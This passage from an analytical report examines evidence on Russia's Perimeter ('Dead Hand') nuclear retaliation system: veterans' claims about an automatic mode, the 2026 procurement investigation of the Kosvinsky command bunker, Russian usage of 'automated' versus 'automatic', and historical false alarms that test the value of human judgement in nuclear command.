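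These additions would help the system survive an attack and reach the missiles afterwards, and neither would take any decision away from people. The claim about space links fits what the Defence Ministry has announced about the missile forces in general. According to another press release in the 2022 issue at rvsn.info, the forces had fully switched to digital communications, equipped their command posts with digital gear down to division level, and were renewing their satellite stations.

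Khalin's most important claim, made in 2026, is that Object 1335 had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike" (*tekhnicheskaya vozmozhnost naneseniya avtomaticheskogo otvetnogo udara* in The Insider's Russian edition). In another passage, quoted by Podvig, he claimed that the system could work "both in automated and in automatic mode". Khodorkovsky summarizes him as writing that Russia's leaders now had virtually reliable technical means of retaliating in either mode.

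Both passages describe what the system can do. Khalin did not claim that Russia keeps it in automatic mode, and as Khodorkovsky reads it, the leadership would first have to switch that mode on. TSN also reports that the leadership would activate the system during a period of immediate military threat. This is very close to what Belyakov supported in 1985, except that there is no mention of notifying the adversary.

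Khalin had excellent access from 2005 to 2010, but his access after that is uncertain because he no longer led the project. He could know from his own work what the component was designed to do. Unless he stayed in contact with the unit, he would have learned from former colleagues whether the component still had that form in 2023 and what orders its crews had. He may also have wanted recognition for a life's work that he could not discuss for most of his career, and an engineer in that position is likely to describe a system in terms of the most it can do.

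### Andreyev on the site's entry into service

According to The Insider, a second officer, Colonel Y. Andreyev, wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after many years of trial operation. The 2023 date supports Khalin's chronology, since experimental duty in 2022 could lead to regular duty a year later. But if Khalin's colleagues were still arranging experimental duty in 2022, there was little time for "many years" of trials. Andreyev may have been counting earlier technical trials at the site, or he may have meant the facility as a whole, whereas Khalin was writing about its automation system.

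The idea that Russia has revived the Dead Hand rests partly on these articles, so their wording matters. LB.ua, following the Danwatch investigation, reports that veterans claimed Russia had *returned* Perimeter to combat readiness, while The Insider's summary says the facility was *placed* on duty. A return implies that Perimeter had been out of service, which contradicts Karakaev, who said it was on combat duty in 2011, and Yesin, who said it was functioning in 2018.

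The accounts are compatible if they concern different equipment. The command missiles could have been on duty throughout, receiving orders from older control equipment or other command posts, while the new component was being tested inside the mountain. On this reading, that component entered regular service in 2023, and nothing had to be reactivated. This is consistent with Podvig's view that nobody ever deactivated the system.

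### Where the accounts clash

The table compares the witnesses' statements on the two points that matter most for automation. "No reported claim" means the published versions of a witness's statement do not address the point.

| Witness | Position | Who or what gives the final order | Automatic retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belyakov, 1985 | Head of the Central Committee's defence industry department | People, by implication | Proposed, for use in a crisis |
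| Yarynich, from 1994 | Colonel who worked on Soviet command and control | Officers in a protected post | Only in delivering the order |
| Karakaev, 2011 | Serving commander of the Strategic Missile Forces | No reported claim | No reported claim |
| Yesin, 2018 | Former chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces | No reported claim | No reported claim |
| Khalin, 2022 and 2026 | Developer, in charge of the new component from 2005 to 2010 | Officers or equipment, depending on the mode | Technically possible |
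| Andreyev, 2025 | Colonel | No reported claim | No reported claim |

The witnesses who discuss the present system agree that Russia has kept it in working order, and some of them also say that the leadership must enable it first. Sources differ on who does this. According to the archived report cited by Adevărul, the General Staff activates the system during an attack, whereas Khodorkovsky says the political leadership does. Podvig's account, in which the General Staff cannot issue the preliminary command alone, supports Khodorkovsky.

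Yarynich and Khalin were describing equipment some twenty years apart, which may explain why they appear to contradict each other about the officers in the bunker. Both could be right if Soviet crews always had the final decision and the component developed after 2005 gave Russia's leaders the option of bypassing the crew. Podvig's claim that this capability already existed in the 1980s is harder to reconcile with that explanation. If he is correct, Yarynich was describing how the forces operated the system rather than everything it could do.

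None of the witnesses claims that anyone has ever switched on an automatic mode. According to Khodorkovsky, Podvig knows of no documentary evidence that the Soviet system worked this way, and Novosti reports that the documents in the 2026 investigation do not confirm that a fully automatic mode exists or works today. The case for a modern automatic mode therefore depends on Khalin alone. Andreyev supports his dates, and the construction records confirm that Russia invested heavily in the site, but neither is evidence of what the control equipment can do without its crew.

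Retired officers who comment on Perimeter in the media add little to this. Two days after the investigation appeared, Colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok told the Russian state news service Vesti (2026) that the system "will set in motion" the strategic nuclear forces if contact with the leadership is lost and nuclear strikes have landed. He did not mention officers taking part, but he was explaining to a general audience why an enemy could never escape retaliation, and he gave no sign of knowing how the equipment works. He may have been attributing to the system something that officers do.

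### What a veterans' newspaper can establish

*Veteran-Raketchik* is a quarterly with close links to the missile forces it covers. The second issue of 2022 opens with a signed Victory Day greeting from Karakaev and carries a message from the council of the forces' veterans' union. Much of the magazine's news comes from the Defence Ministry's press department. The first issue of 2026, also at rvsn.info (2026), includes reports on newly commissioned lieutenants receiving the keys to their flats and on a major who won a world kettlebell-lifting title. It also has a long article on the missile units of 1958 by a historian at one of the ministry's research institutes.

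Khalin probably did not invent the project, since many of his readers served in the same forces and some would have known his colleagues. The dates he gives also fit other evidence. It is reasonable to conclude from his articles that Russia developed a new control component after 2005, that it was meant for Object 1335, and that at least one of its senior developers considered automatic retaliation one of its functions.

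They are much weaker evidence of how well the component works. A commemorative newspaper is meant to celebrate achievements, so its editors have little reason to print stories about failed tests or features the customer rejected. Readers who know better may be unable to correct an error without revealing secrets. "Virtually reliable" is a developer's opinion of his own product, and no outsider has seen test results that would support it.

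The newspaper's standing also does not make its articles official statements. Censors may have approved Khalin's claims because Moscow wanted foreign governments to read them, or because the claims seemed too vague to do harm. Nobody may have checked them carefully. A ministry text in the same 2022 issue describes the missile forces as ready to carry out their tasks on the order of the president, which is the usual official wording and is compatible with either mode.

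A developer knows which modes he built, but his testimony cannot establish the rules for using them. Whether the president would ever select the automatic mode, and whether the crew could then override it, depends on operational orders that a retired general may never have seen and could not lawfully publish. Khalin's articles therefore cannot rule out that Russia has a working automatic mode and a standing instruction never to use it.

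## Construction records from the Kosvinsky command post

Khalin and Andreyev wrote about Object 1335 as retired or serving officers with a stake in its reputation. Procurement records differ because officials and contractors produced them at the time for practical purposes. On 26 September 2026, the Danish investigative organization Danwatch, the British newspaper *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center published a joint investigation of the site that relied largely on such records.

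### How the journalists worked

Danwatch collected the records from a public Russian procurement database over many months in 2024. The Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, so the journalists used computer scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus to obtain more than two million documents. The Insider puts the total at about 2.5 million documents and public records, with procurement files going back to 2011. Both totals include records on other missile bases. Danwatch refers to thousands of procurement documents and original blueprints for Object 1335.

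The journalists checked the records against satellite images and photographs that soldiers of Unit 20003, which runs the site, had posted on social media. According to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, which retells the *Sunday Times* article at length, the photographs show an entrance built into the mountain and a machine-gun cupola beside it. Another picture appears to show a uniformed man in a tunnel that matches the building documents, which describe tunnels four to ten metres wide and tall. Nobody has confirmed where he was standing. Novosti called the published pictures the first from inside the complex, but LBC's *Russia plotting nuclear domesday bunker underneath remote mountain* reported that *The Sunday Times* could not obtain any pictures from inside the bunker.

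Former soldiers also told the journalists about the site, and one recalled that buses could carry staff through the tunnels. The poster on the unit's history gave dates that were not in the procurement files.

### What Russia bought

NV's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* has the fullest list of purchases. Between 2018 and August 2024, Russia ordered at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement and about 600 kilometres of electrical cable for Object 1335, along with 21 substations and 95 pieces of heavy machinery. Danwatch counted only what it could document with certainty and thinks the real quantities were probably larger.

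Other outlets give different figures. *The Sunday Times* reported about 20,000 tonnes of steel. Mint's *Russian president Putin’s secret nuclear command bunker amid tensions with West* gives 24,000 tons of steel and more than 62,000 tons of cement, almost exactly Danwatch's figures converted into American short tons.

Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, estimated that the cement would make around 150,000 cubic metres of concrete. That is 377 kilograms of cement per cubic metre, a normal proportion for structural concrete. The Insider and LBC instead report enough concrete for 150,000 *square* metres. This may be a separate, cautious estimate of the floor area the concrete could provide, or one of the outlets may have confused the units.

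The tunnels described in the tender documents have cross-sections of 20 to 60 square metres. Lining a round tunnel of 40 square metres with half a metre of concrete takes about 12 cubic metres per metre of length, so 150,000 cubic metres would line roughly 12 kilometres. The actual length of new tunnel is probably much shorter, because floors, internal walls and entrances also need concrete. Some of the cement may also have gone into expanding the military camp outside the mountain, which the documents cover as well.

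Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. The table compares the totals in NV's list with the figures for 2020 alone, which come from The Insider and, for the drilling parts, from Dnes.bg.

| Item | Total, 2018 to August 2024 | 2020 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical cable | about 600 km | 361.4 km |
| Lamps | 14,000 | 5,429 |
| Transformers | 30 | 30 |
| Ventilation units | 182 | 160 |
| Rock-drilling parts | 648 | 648 |

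If both sets of figures are right, more than half the cable and nearly all the ventilation units date from a single year. Mint's total of 160 ventilation units is probably the 2020 figure. The contracts move from tunnelling to structural work, then to ventilation and power, and finally to interior finishing. The drilling parts and the ventilation units date from the same year, so the tunnelling and ventilation stages must have overlapped.

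Work outside the mountain went on longer. Satellite images show large heaps of excavated rock, a new road and what appear to be six new entrances in addition to the original three. According to Novosti, new entrances were built between 2022 and 2025.

The records mention at least 24 underground spaces connected to a compressed-air system. The main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart in a straight line. Novosti and Mint report more than 300 metres of rock above the complex, while Antena 3 puts it 1.5 kilometres down. The mountain rises to 1,519 metres above sea level and the village at its foot is at about 400 metres, so tunnels level with the village could have no more than about 1.1 kilometres of rock above them. Antena 3 may have mistaken the mountain's height for the bunker's depth.

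### The site since 1982

According to Podvig's translation of the poster, Soviet engineers first proposed a command post of "absolute" protection between 1975 and 1980. They showed that antennas could work from deep underground, and a design bureau began looking for a site. In February 1981 the Military-Industrial Commission ordered technical proposals for "Grot" as a backup central command post of the Strategic Missile Forces. Surveyors measured the rock's electrical conductivity and confirmed that radio signals could pass through it unusually well. Construction began under a further decision of 25 January 1982 and, by this account, has never ended.

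Western specialists knew about the post long before the 2026 investigation. NTI, a US organization that works on nuclear security, lists it among Russia's deep underground sites and compares it to Raven Rock, the American military's reserve command bunker in Pennsylvania. NTI also cites reports from 2016 that Russia was modernizing and expanding dozens of underground sites, so the orders that began in 2018 may be part of a wider programme.

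Putin referred to a project of this kind at a meeting with military commanders in November 2020, and the Kremlin published a transcript of the meeting. He said much depended on whether the nuclear forces' control systems could survive and keep working in combat. He also said he had heard that "an absolutely secure facility for controlling strategic nuclear forces" was "nearing completion" and would have a very high safety margin (LBC's translation).

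Putin did not name Kosvinsky in the quoted remarks, but Object 1335 is the most likely candidate because "absolutely secure" closely resembles the poster's term for the site and the remarks date from the peak year of purchases. If he meant Object 1335, "nearing completion" was optimistic, because the ministry kept ordering material until at least August 2024 and Andreyev dated the site's entry into service to 2023. Putin was discussing whether the control system would survive an attack, and the published extracts contain nothing about who or what would make a decision inside the facility.

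### Reactivated or never switched off

Danwatch's headline calls the doomsday system "reactivated", and its article reports that military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant. Lewis, who studied the documents, called a return to service "the simplest explanation" for them. According to *Rusia a reactivat „Muntele Apocalipsei”*, a Romanian retelling of the Danwatch article, he reasoned that the mountain contains the Dead Hand's headquarters, so a massive renovation suggests that it will do what its designers intended. Lewis admitted that this was a bold claim, but said that he then consulted his own sources inside and outside Russia and they confirmed his suspicion.

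Weber thought a reactivation was consistent with a decade of growing Russian investment in delivery systems, warheads and command systems. Røseth was more cautious about the past but told *The Times* that Perimeter would "once again be given priority" because Russia sees itself as in conflict with the West.

Podvig rejects the idea of a revival but accepts that Russia recently completed a significant upgrade. In his view, the poster's chronology "leaves no doubt" that the site had been operating for some time and had not been deactivated. He also considers Object 1335 only one of many reserve command posts. He expects the modernization to have expanded its capabilities but has seen nothing to suggest that its function changed. He found the Dossier Center's article the most detailed of the three and noted that it did not describe the site as reactivated. He also disclosed that the article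 quoted him.

Podvig's case is strong for Perimeter as a whole, since Karakaev and Yesin both described it as working before the investigation. It is weaker for Kosvinsky itself. Forty years of construction does not prove that crews were on duty there throughout, and a unit's commemorative poster is unlikely to give much space to periods of neglect. The Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV refers to a decline in the 1990s, which is plausible given Russia's finances at the time.

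The evidence that the site was dormant is even weaker, since it consists mainly of what unnamed analysts believed. According to Khalin, a new control component reached the mountain by 2010, eight years before the large orders began, which would have been odd for an abandoned site. Weber himself recalled that the complex had always been a very high priority for Western intelligence. Lewis's sources may know more, but other researchers cannot check what they told him.

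The purchases of steel, cement and cable cannot show whether a working command post was being renovated or an abandoned one revived, because both would require these materials. Routine orders for food, heating fuel and repairs would be more useful. The procurement files go back to 2011, so they might show whether the mountain was in regular use before 2018, but the published findings focus on the later construction.

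### What the records can establish

The documents are good evidence of how much Russia built and roughly when. They are less precise about when anything started working, because a contract's date does not show when a crew switched on the equipment. Christensen points out that Danwatch does not specify exactly what the materials were used for, so even the layout of the new sections is partly a reconstruction.

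The records also contain evidence of protection against attack. The ministry bought filters against chemical and biological agents and radioactive dust, and earthquake-resistant air-conditioning equipment, which would also help the equipment survive the shock of a nearby explosion. The "explosion-proof" heaters on the list are weaker evidence. In mining, the term normally means that a device will not ignite surrounding gas or dust, which is little indication that it would survive a bomb. Mint's list includes "blast-resistant" equipment, which may be a misunderstanding of the same term.

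One procurement document describes Object 1335 as a place for control, communications and security systems, with permanent facilities for personnel on combat duty and in routine operations. Russia therefore planned for a crew, and it spent heavily on giving them breathable air after an attack. This is evidence against an unmanned machine inside the mountain, but it does not establish that the crew must approve a launch, because officers could be on duty in either of the modes Khalin described.

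Contracts for building materials contain no information about software, how the operating mode is chosen or the orders a crew would follow. This gap is not evidence that automatic equipment is absent, because contractors needed licences from the Federal Security Service for work involving state secrets, and Moscow would be very unlikely to buy its launch-control equipment through a public database. The collection therefore probably contains far more about civil engineering than about the systems that matter most for automation.

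### What five megawatts of cooling implies

The Dossier Center found that Russia bought refrigeration equipment with a combined capacity of about 5 megawatts for the site in 2019. NV reports that that much capacity would be needed to remove heat from communications systems, transmitters, computers and other electronics running continuously underground. LB.ua describes this purpose only as the journalists' assumption.

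A rough heat budget shows how much computing this could mean. The quantities of lamps and ventilation units come from the procurement records, and the rest are round figures chosen for illustration:

- Half of the cooling plant is a reserve in case the other half fails, which leaves 2.5 megawatts.
- The 14,000 lamps give off 40 watts each, or about 0.56 megawatts.
- The 182 ventilation units give off 5 kilowatts each, or about 0.91 megawatts.
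- A staff of 500 gives off 100 watts per person, or 0.05 megawatts.

These sources add up to about 1.5 megawatts and leave 1 megawatt for transmitters, pumps, power equipment and computers. If computers used all of it, that would be enough for about 100 server racks at 10 kilowatts each. If the cooling plant had no reserve, nearly 3.5 megawatts would remain, enough for about 350 racks. But a powerful long-wave transmitter alone could use up much of either amount, and warm, damp summer air drawn into cold tunnels would add to the load.

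The purchase is therefore consistent with a busy communications centre. It could also support substantial computing, but does not show that there is any. Nor is it evidence of automatic launch, which needs very little computing power. Checking a reserve post's three launch conditions is simple, and the Soviet proposal to automate it relied on the computers of 1985. Software that analysed large amounts of sensor data would need more computing power, but the heat from the computers running it would be indistinguishable from that of any other equipment.

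### The Russian response

The Kremlin did not answer the three outlets' questions. Blick's *Nukleare Kommandozentrale*, published in Switzerland on 28 September, noted that the presidential office had not officially confirmed a reactivation. Neither the Kremlin nor the Defence Ministry appears to have commented on the findings in the first days of October.

Dnes.bg reports that many experts share Weber's suspicion that Russia deliberately left evidence of the work visible. The authorities' attempts to restrict the database are evidence against deliberate exposure of the documents, although Russia could not have hidden spoil heaps and new roads from satellites. Moscow may have wanted foreign governments to notice the construction without wanting journalists to work out the total amount of cable.

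State-owned media repeated the findings without disputing them. On 27 September the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (2026) that the army had modernized Perimeter. It quoted Lewis and Røseth and added that the system had been on combat duty since 1985, which agrees with Podvig's account.

The article went much further on automation, claiming that an autonomous control system, "a complex software package based on artificial intelligence", decides whether to launch the command missiles. It said the software analyses data from early-warning radars and from seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, and can act without an order from the Defence Ministry. It said the leadership can instead start a countdown like the one Perimeter's designers abandoned.

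Rossiyskaya Gazeta gives no source for these claims. The article quotes a developer named "Vladimir Yarynin", apparently a garbled reference to Yarynich, who had argued the opposite. The passage reads like a compilation of older popular accounts, and its appearance in a government newspaper does not make it an official disclosure. A day later Rodina, a history magazine from the same publisher, also covered the investigation. It called Perimeter an "automated" system, said its purpose was to deliver orders, and did not mention artificial intelligence.

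## The words "automated" and "automatic" in Russian usage

Rodina called Perimeter an "automated" system, while Khalin claimed that Object 1335 could also work in an "automatic" mode. Russian engineers use the two words for different divisions of work between people and machines. Everyday English has no settled distinction between them, and Russian journalists often ignore the one engineers make, so readers can draw the wrong conclusion about nuclear command from either word.

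### The definitions in the state standard

The distinction comes from a Soviet terminology standard, *ГОСТ 34.003-90* (GOST 34.003-90; Zaidenberg, Irz, Kostyukov and colleagues, 1990). The state standards committee approved it in December 1990 to replace two older standards, and it took effect on 1 January 1992. Its terms were compulsory in official technical documentation but only recommended for reference books and textbooks, and newspapers never had to follow them. Russia still maintains the series, and a companion standard on documentation for automated systems, *ГОСТ 34.201-2020* (2020), came into force in January 2022.

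The 1990 standard defines an automated system as one consisting of "personnel and a set of means for automating their activity". A separate entry defines the equipment as every component of the system "except people". RD 50-680-88, a Soviet guideline from the same period, calls automated systems "organizational-technical".

An appendix to the standard defines two kinds of process:

- People and automation equipment carry out an *automated* process together.
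- An *automatic* process takes place without human participation.

An automated system has automatic parts by definition, because the standard describes a task of such a system as a formalized set of "automatic actions". In the early-warning system, for example, software grades an alarm automatically, but duty officers remain part of the system. In Perimeter, a silo missile launches automatically when it receives the radio signal, but the system as a whole is still automated rather than automatic if an officer has to order the launch of the command missile.

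The standard does not specify what the people in an automated system must do. It defines control as assessing a situation, choosing an action and carrying it out, without reserving any of these steps for a person. It describes a "dialogue mode", in which someone evaluates the information on the screen and directs the work accordingly, but this is only one way of running an automated system. Both a crew that weighs the evidence before launching and a crew that only keeps the computers running would count as personnel. The only entry on military systems concerns their ability to survive attack, resist interference and avoid breakdowns. The word "automated" is therefore good evidence that a system includes people, but weak evidence that they make any decisions.

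### The combat-control system of the Strategic Missile Forces

The main network that carries orders to Russia's land-based missiles is called the automated combat-control system (*avtomatizirovannaya sistema boevogo upravleniya*). According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008), Nikolai Solovtsov, then commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, said in June 2008 that the system's third generation could send launch orders, receive reports and monitor individual missiles, with backup radio and satellite channels running directly to the silos. It also had an "automated" capability to change attack options and retarget missiles. By the standard's definition, this means that people take part in the retargeting, whereas "automatic" retargeting would happen without anyone's involvement.

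Karakaev later announced a fourth generation of "automated control systems" with triple-redundant communications, according to DefenceTalk's *Strategic Missile Forces upgrade command and control systems*. In 2015 a Defence Ministry spokesman said that the new equipment considerably increased the probability and range of order delivery, according to Interfax's *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system*. These improvements help orders arrive without taking the launch decision away from anyone. The word "automated" is also common outside the nuclear forces. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a long-running effort to build an "automated" command system for Russia's forces and weapons in general.

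Karakaev has said that the system for delivering combat orders is "automated" but "not automatic", according to a paraphrase in Knowt's study notes on the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). He also rejected the idea that advances in artificial intelligence would lead Russia to abandon human duty shifts.

This is a second-hand English paraphrase, so its exact wording is weak evidence, but it agrees with the system's official name. Karakaev had an obvious interest in reassuring people that his officers were in control. His statement also covers only the delivery of orders, not how software assesses a warning or what happens at a reserve command post that has lost contact with Moscow. Even for delivery, it must be read as a description of the whole system, because a silo that responds to a command missile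 needs no action by its crew.

### How translation changes the meaning

In April 2011 the Polish trade publication Altair reported that the Strategic Missile Forces had begun to introduce a new, fourth-generation "automatic" (*automatyczny*) system for commanding Russia's nuclear forces (*Nowy system dowodzenia RWSN*, 2011). The system was digital communications equipment, which Karakaev had called automated. If the report were translated into English with "automatic", readers would think that no person takes part in nuclear command. They might also conclude that the three earlier generations had worked without people, and that Russia had therefore been running a doomsday machine for decades.

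The Russian *avtonomnyi* ("autonomous") often means able to work without outside supplies or connections, as a generator does. A bunker with its own power and filtered air is autonomous in this sense even when it has officers working inside. In English writing about weapons, "autonomous" usually means that a machine chooses its own actions, so readers may wrongly think that "an autonomous command post" has no people in it.

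A correct translation can also mislead, because English speakers often use "automated" for what a Russian engineer would call automatic. An article in War on the Rocks describes an "automated nuclear weapons system" as one in which leaders delegate launch authority to a computer. A reader used to that meaning would misunderstand DefenceTalk's accurate phrase "automated control systems". Even Podvig, who knows the Russian terms well, wrote in English in September 2026 of an "automated mode" that needs "no further human input", and called the same thing "automatic" in his next paragraph. A reader who applied that usage to Khalin's claim about automated and automatic modes would think both exclude people and miss the distinction.

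Translators have little agreed vocabulary. The European Leadership Network's survey found that the lack of a common language complicated discussion even within countries, and proposed adding artificial intelligence terms to the nuclear glossary shared by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that states still have no shared understanding of "human-in-the-loop" or "human control".

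### Three Russian outlets on one system

Russian journalists writing for Russian readers blur the words as well. The table compares three accounts of Perimeter from 2026.

| Outlet | Description of Perimeter | What starts the retaliation | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBC, January | An "automated" (*avtomatizirovannaya*) system of guaranteed retaliation | Perimeter's software, if nobody answers its queries | The General Staff can call off the strike if it answers; leaders can activate the system by hand |
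| Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 27 September | A system of "automatic" (*avtomaticheskogo*) retaliation | An "autonomous" control system based on artificial intelligence | Leaders can start or stop a timer |
| Vesti, 28 September | A system for controlling a retaliatory strike | Perimeter "will set in motion" the nuclear forces | None mentioned |

The choice of adjective does not reliably show what kind of system each outlet is describing. RBC used "automated", the engineers' term for a system that includes people, but described software that makes the decision without them. Rossiyskaya Gazeta applied "automatic" to the strike rather than the system. Vesti used neither word.

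RBC also wrote that automation excludes the influence of the "human factor". In Russian this phrase often refers to human error, as in reports on air crashes, so the claim may be weaker than it sounds in English. RBC could have meant only that machines prevent mistakes, although the rest of its description leaves little for people to do.

These accounts are not independent evidence. In January RBC attributed the claims about both the self-activating system and the timer to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, eight months before the newspaper repeated them in its coverage of the Kosvinsky investigation. The addition of artificial intelligence may reflect a loose use of the term that annoys some Russian specialists. According to a review by the NATO Defense College, Vasily Burenok, who heads the Defence Ministry's leading institute for military artificial intelligence, has complained that the media and military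 writers apply the term to automated command systems and simple algorithms.

### Podvig's argument about the red light

Even if every writer used "automated" and "automatic" correctly, the distinction would be less informative than it seems. Podvig sees little difference between an officer who must turn a key when a red light comes on and a circuit wired to the same light, so he worries more about the earlier steps of assessing warning data and issuing the preliminary command. He adds that the United States has also automated part of its early warning assessment, and that keeping people at these steps may not matter if they act as mechanically as the officer with the key.

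Suppose the light comes on falsely with probability *p*, and the officer refuses to act on a false light with probability *q*. The probability of a mistaken launch order is then *p*(1 − *q*). For a circuit, *q* is zero. It is also zero for an officer who always obeys the light, so Podvig's comparison is exact in that case. If the officer would refuse half the time, a mistaken order is half as likely.

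No public source establishes that the crew of a Russian bunker may decline to launch, so it is unknown whether *q* is zero there. The crew might have grounds to refuse, for example if their instruments registered explosions but people at another post they could still reach had felt nothing. Refusal also has a drawback for the planner, because an officer willing to doubt a false warning may also doubt a real one.

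The comparison is also weaker if the leadership issues the preliminary command early. Normally it would do so only after detecting an attack, so the post would rely on its sensors only briefly. Under the Soviet proposal of 1985, the leadership would have switched the system to automatic at the start of a crisis. A ten-day crisis is 480 times as long as the half-hour flight of an American missile, which leaves far more time for a failed radio link and a faulty sensor to coincide. The officer's ability to refuse therefore matters much more during such a crisis than during an attack.

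Stefanovich, the IMEMO researcher, shares Podvig's concern about the earlier steps. He accepts that a person always remains in Perimeter's decision chain, but sees a greater threat in officers basing their view of a situation entirely on a machine's conclusions. They would still be present at each stage but would have nothing to check those conclusions against.

### Officers and checklists in June 1980

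Podvig's evidence that people can act mechanically when they assess a warning comes from the United States. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023), he used declassified documents to reconstruct two incidents in which a faulty 47-cent computer chip made screens in American command centres show random numbers of incoming missiles.

At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent the bomber crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines. At 2:28 NORAD, the North American air defence command that received data from all the sensors, reported that none of them had detected anything. By 2:49 staff at every command post were convinced that the data were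 false, but the Pentagon's duty officer still raised the emergency conference to a more serious level. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off two minutes later, and the alert ended at 2:58.

The error returned three days later. By then staff knew that the system was producing false messages, but the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. It continued its alert for 13 minutes after the other centres had closed their conference.

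The duty officers could see that their centres' satellites and radars had found no attack, but they still gave great weight to a display of random numbers. Podvig concluded that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". He asked readers to imagine the same officers facing an assessment screen generated by artificial intelligence, when even the senior centre they called for advice might not know how the software worked.

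The case supports his point about procedure better than it supports a claim that the people were useless. The officers took reversible steps, NORAD gave the right answer within three minutes, and nobody came close to ordering a launch. But the officers had no approved way to stop. As Podvig remarks, their checklist had no option for saying that they did not trust the equipment.

### The preliminary command sent by mistake

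In the mid-1970s, a Soviet malfunction produced a false alert order. All but one of about thirty command centres recognized it as false. The exception was a missile division, which went through the procedures and raised its readiness. In September 2026, following Yarynich's book, Podvig identified the order as a preliminary command from the command centre of the Strategic Missile Forces. The malfunction tested people at one of the two steps that worry him most.

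The centres received the command in parallel, so a correct decision at one did not stop another from acting. If each of thirty centres had an independent one-in-thirty chance of obeying a false order, the probability that at least one would obey is 1 − (29/30)³⁰, or about 64 percent. A success rate of 29 in 30 is still impressive, since equipment that simply obeyed would have carried out the order everywhere.

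One division obeyed the false preliminary command, but the consequences were limited because, by design, such a command launches nothing. Officers elsewhere used their judgement and kept the error from spreading through the whole force. A false launch order would be more dangerous, but it would also need valid codes, which a random fault is very unlikely to produce.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

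Petrov was the commander on duty at a warning bunker near Moscow just after midnight on 26 September 1983, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol's *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). The satellites had registered sunlight and clouds as missiles. In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that he did not report an incoming attack, was officially reprimanded and "saved the world".

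Podvig admires Petrov's decision but disputes the consequences attributed to it. In a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he says Petrov could not have kept the alarm to himself, because the computer had already passed it on. At least three command centres stood above his: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognized the error. If they had all failed, the result at worst would have been a preliminary command, and no missiles would have launched without nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

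That certainty is hard to justify fully. Podvig himself writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the alarm. The higher centres might have caught the error, but they would have relied on output from the same computer, and confirmation from Petrov would have made them less likely to doubt it. Podvig's argument about the explosions is stronger, because it depends on Soviet launch procedure rather than on how alert other officers were that night.

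Petrov was also unusually well qualified to question the computer's warning. He was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting the warning system's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He knew that the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The alarm was also implausible because few people would expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles. An officer without his training might have confirmed a report of 500 missiles.

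The stages above Petrov worked in series, unlike the thirty command centres, so one person's doubt could stop the error from reaching anyone further up. If four stages each independently missed a false alarm half the time, all four would miss it only one time in sixteen. The advantage shrinks if every stage looks at the same screen or follows the same checklist. Adding more officers therefore helps much less than giving one of them a separate source of evidence and the authority to contradict the machine.

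Russia's warning service claims that people still make the final decision on whether a detected launch is genuine. According to an official account quoted in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, staff did this in March 2022 by analysing the flight of a North Korean missile that their equipment had detected. A North Korean launch in peacetime was an easy test, because the staff had no reason to expect an attack on Russia. The 2001 chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* assumed that a serious international crisis would precede almost any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officers on duty in such a crisis would already be expecting missiles, so they would have more reason than Petrov did to believe a false alarm.

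## Public threats that invoke the Dead Hand since 2022

Russian officials have made many nuclear threats since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but they have rarely mentioned the Dead Hand. The only case of a serving official invoking it appears to be a social media post by Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, on 31 July 2025. Most of the other mentions came from commentators in the days after the Kosvinsky investigation appeared.

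### The record

| Date | Speaker and position | Remark | Occasion | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council and former president | Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" can be | Online quarrel with Trump | Trump announced a submarine deployment; the Kremlin urged caution |
| 28 September 2026 | Alexander Kazakov, political philosopher | Perimeter has always worked, around the clock | Kosvinsky investigation | None reported |
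| 28 September 2026 | Mikhail Khodaryonok, colonel and military commentator | Perimeter "will set in motion" the nuclear forces | Kosvinsky investigation | None reported |
| 30 September 2026 | Life.ru, a Russian tabloid site | The machine makes the decision | Kosvinsky investigation | None reported |
| 1 October 2026 (date of the report) | Stanislav Krapivnik, former US Army officer | A command missile launches if nobody stops it within about 20 minutes | Kosvinsky investigation | None reported |

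Life.ru's *Автоматика Судного дня* (2026) claims that in recent years Russian officials and experts have brought up Perimeter in response to any external threat, but Medvedev is the only official it cites from those years. The only other official it cites, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, confirmed in 2018 that the system still worked effectively.

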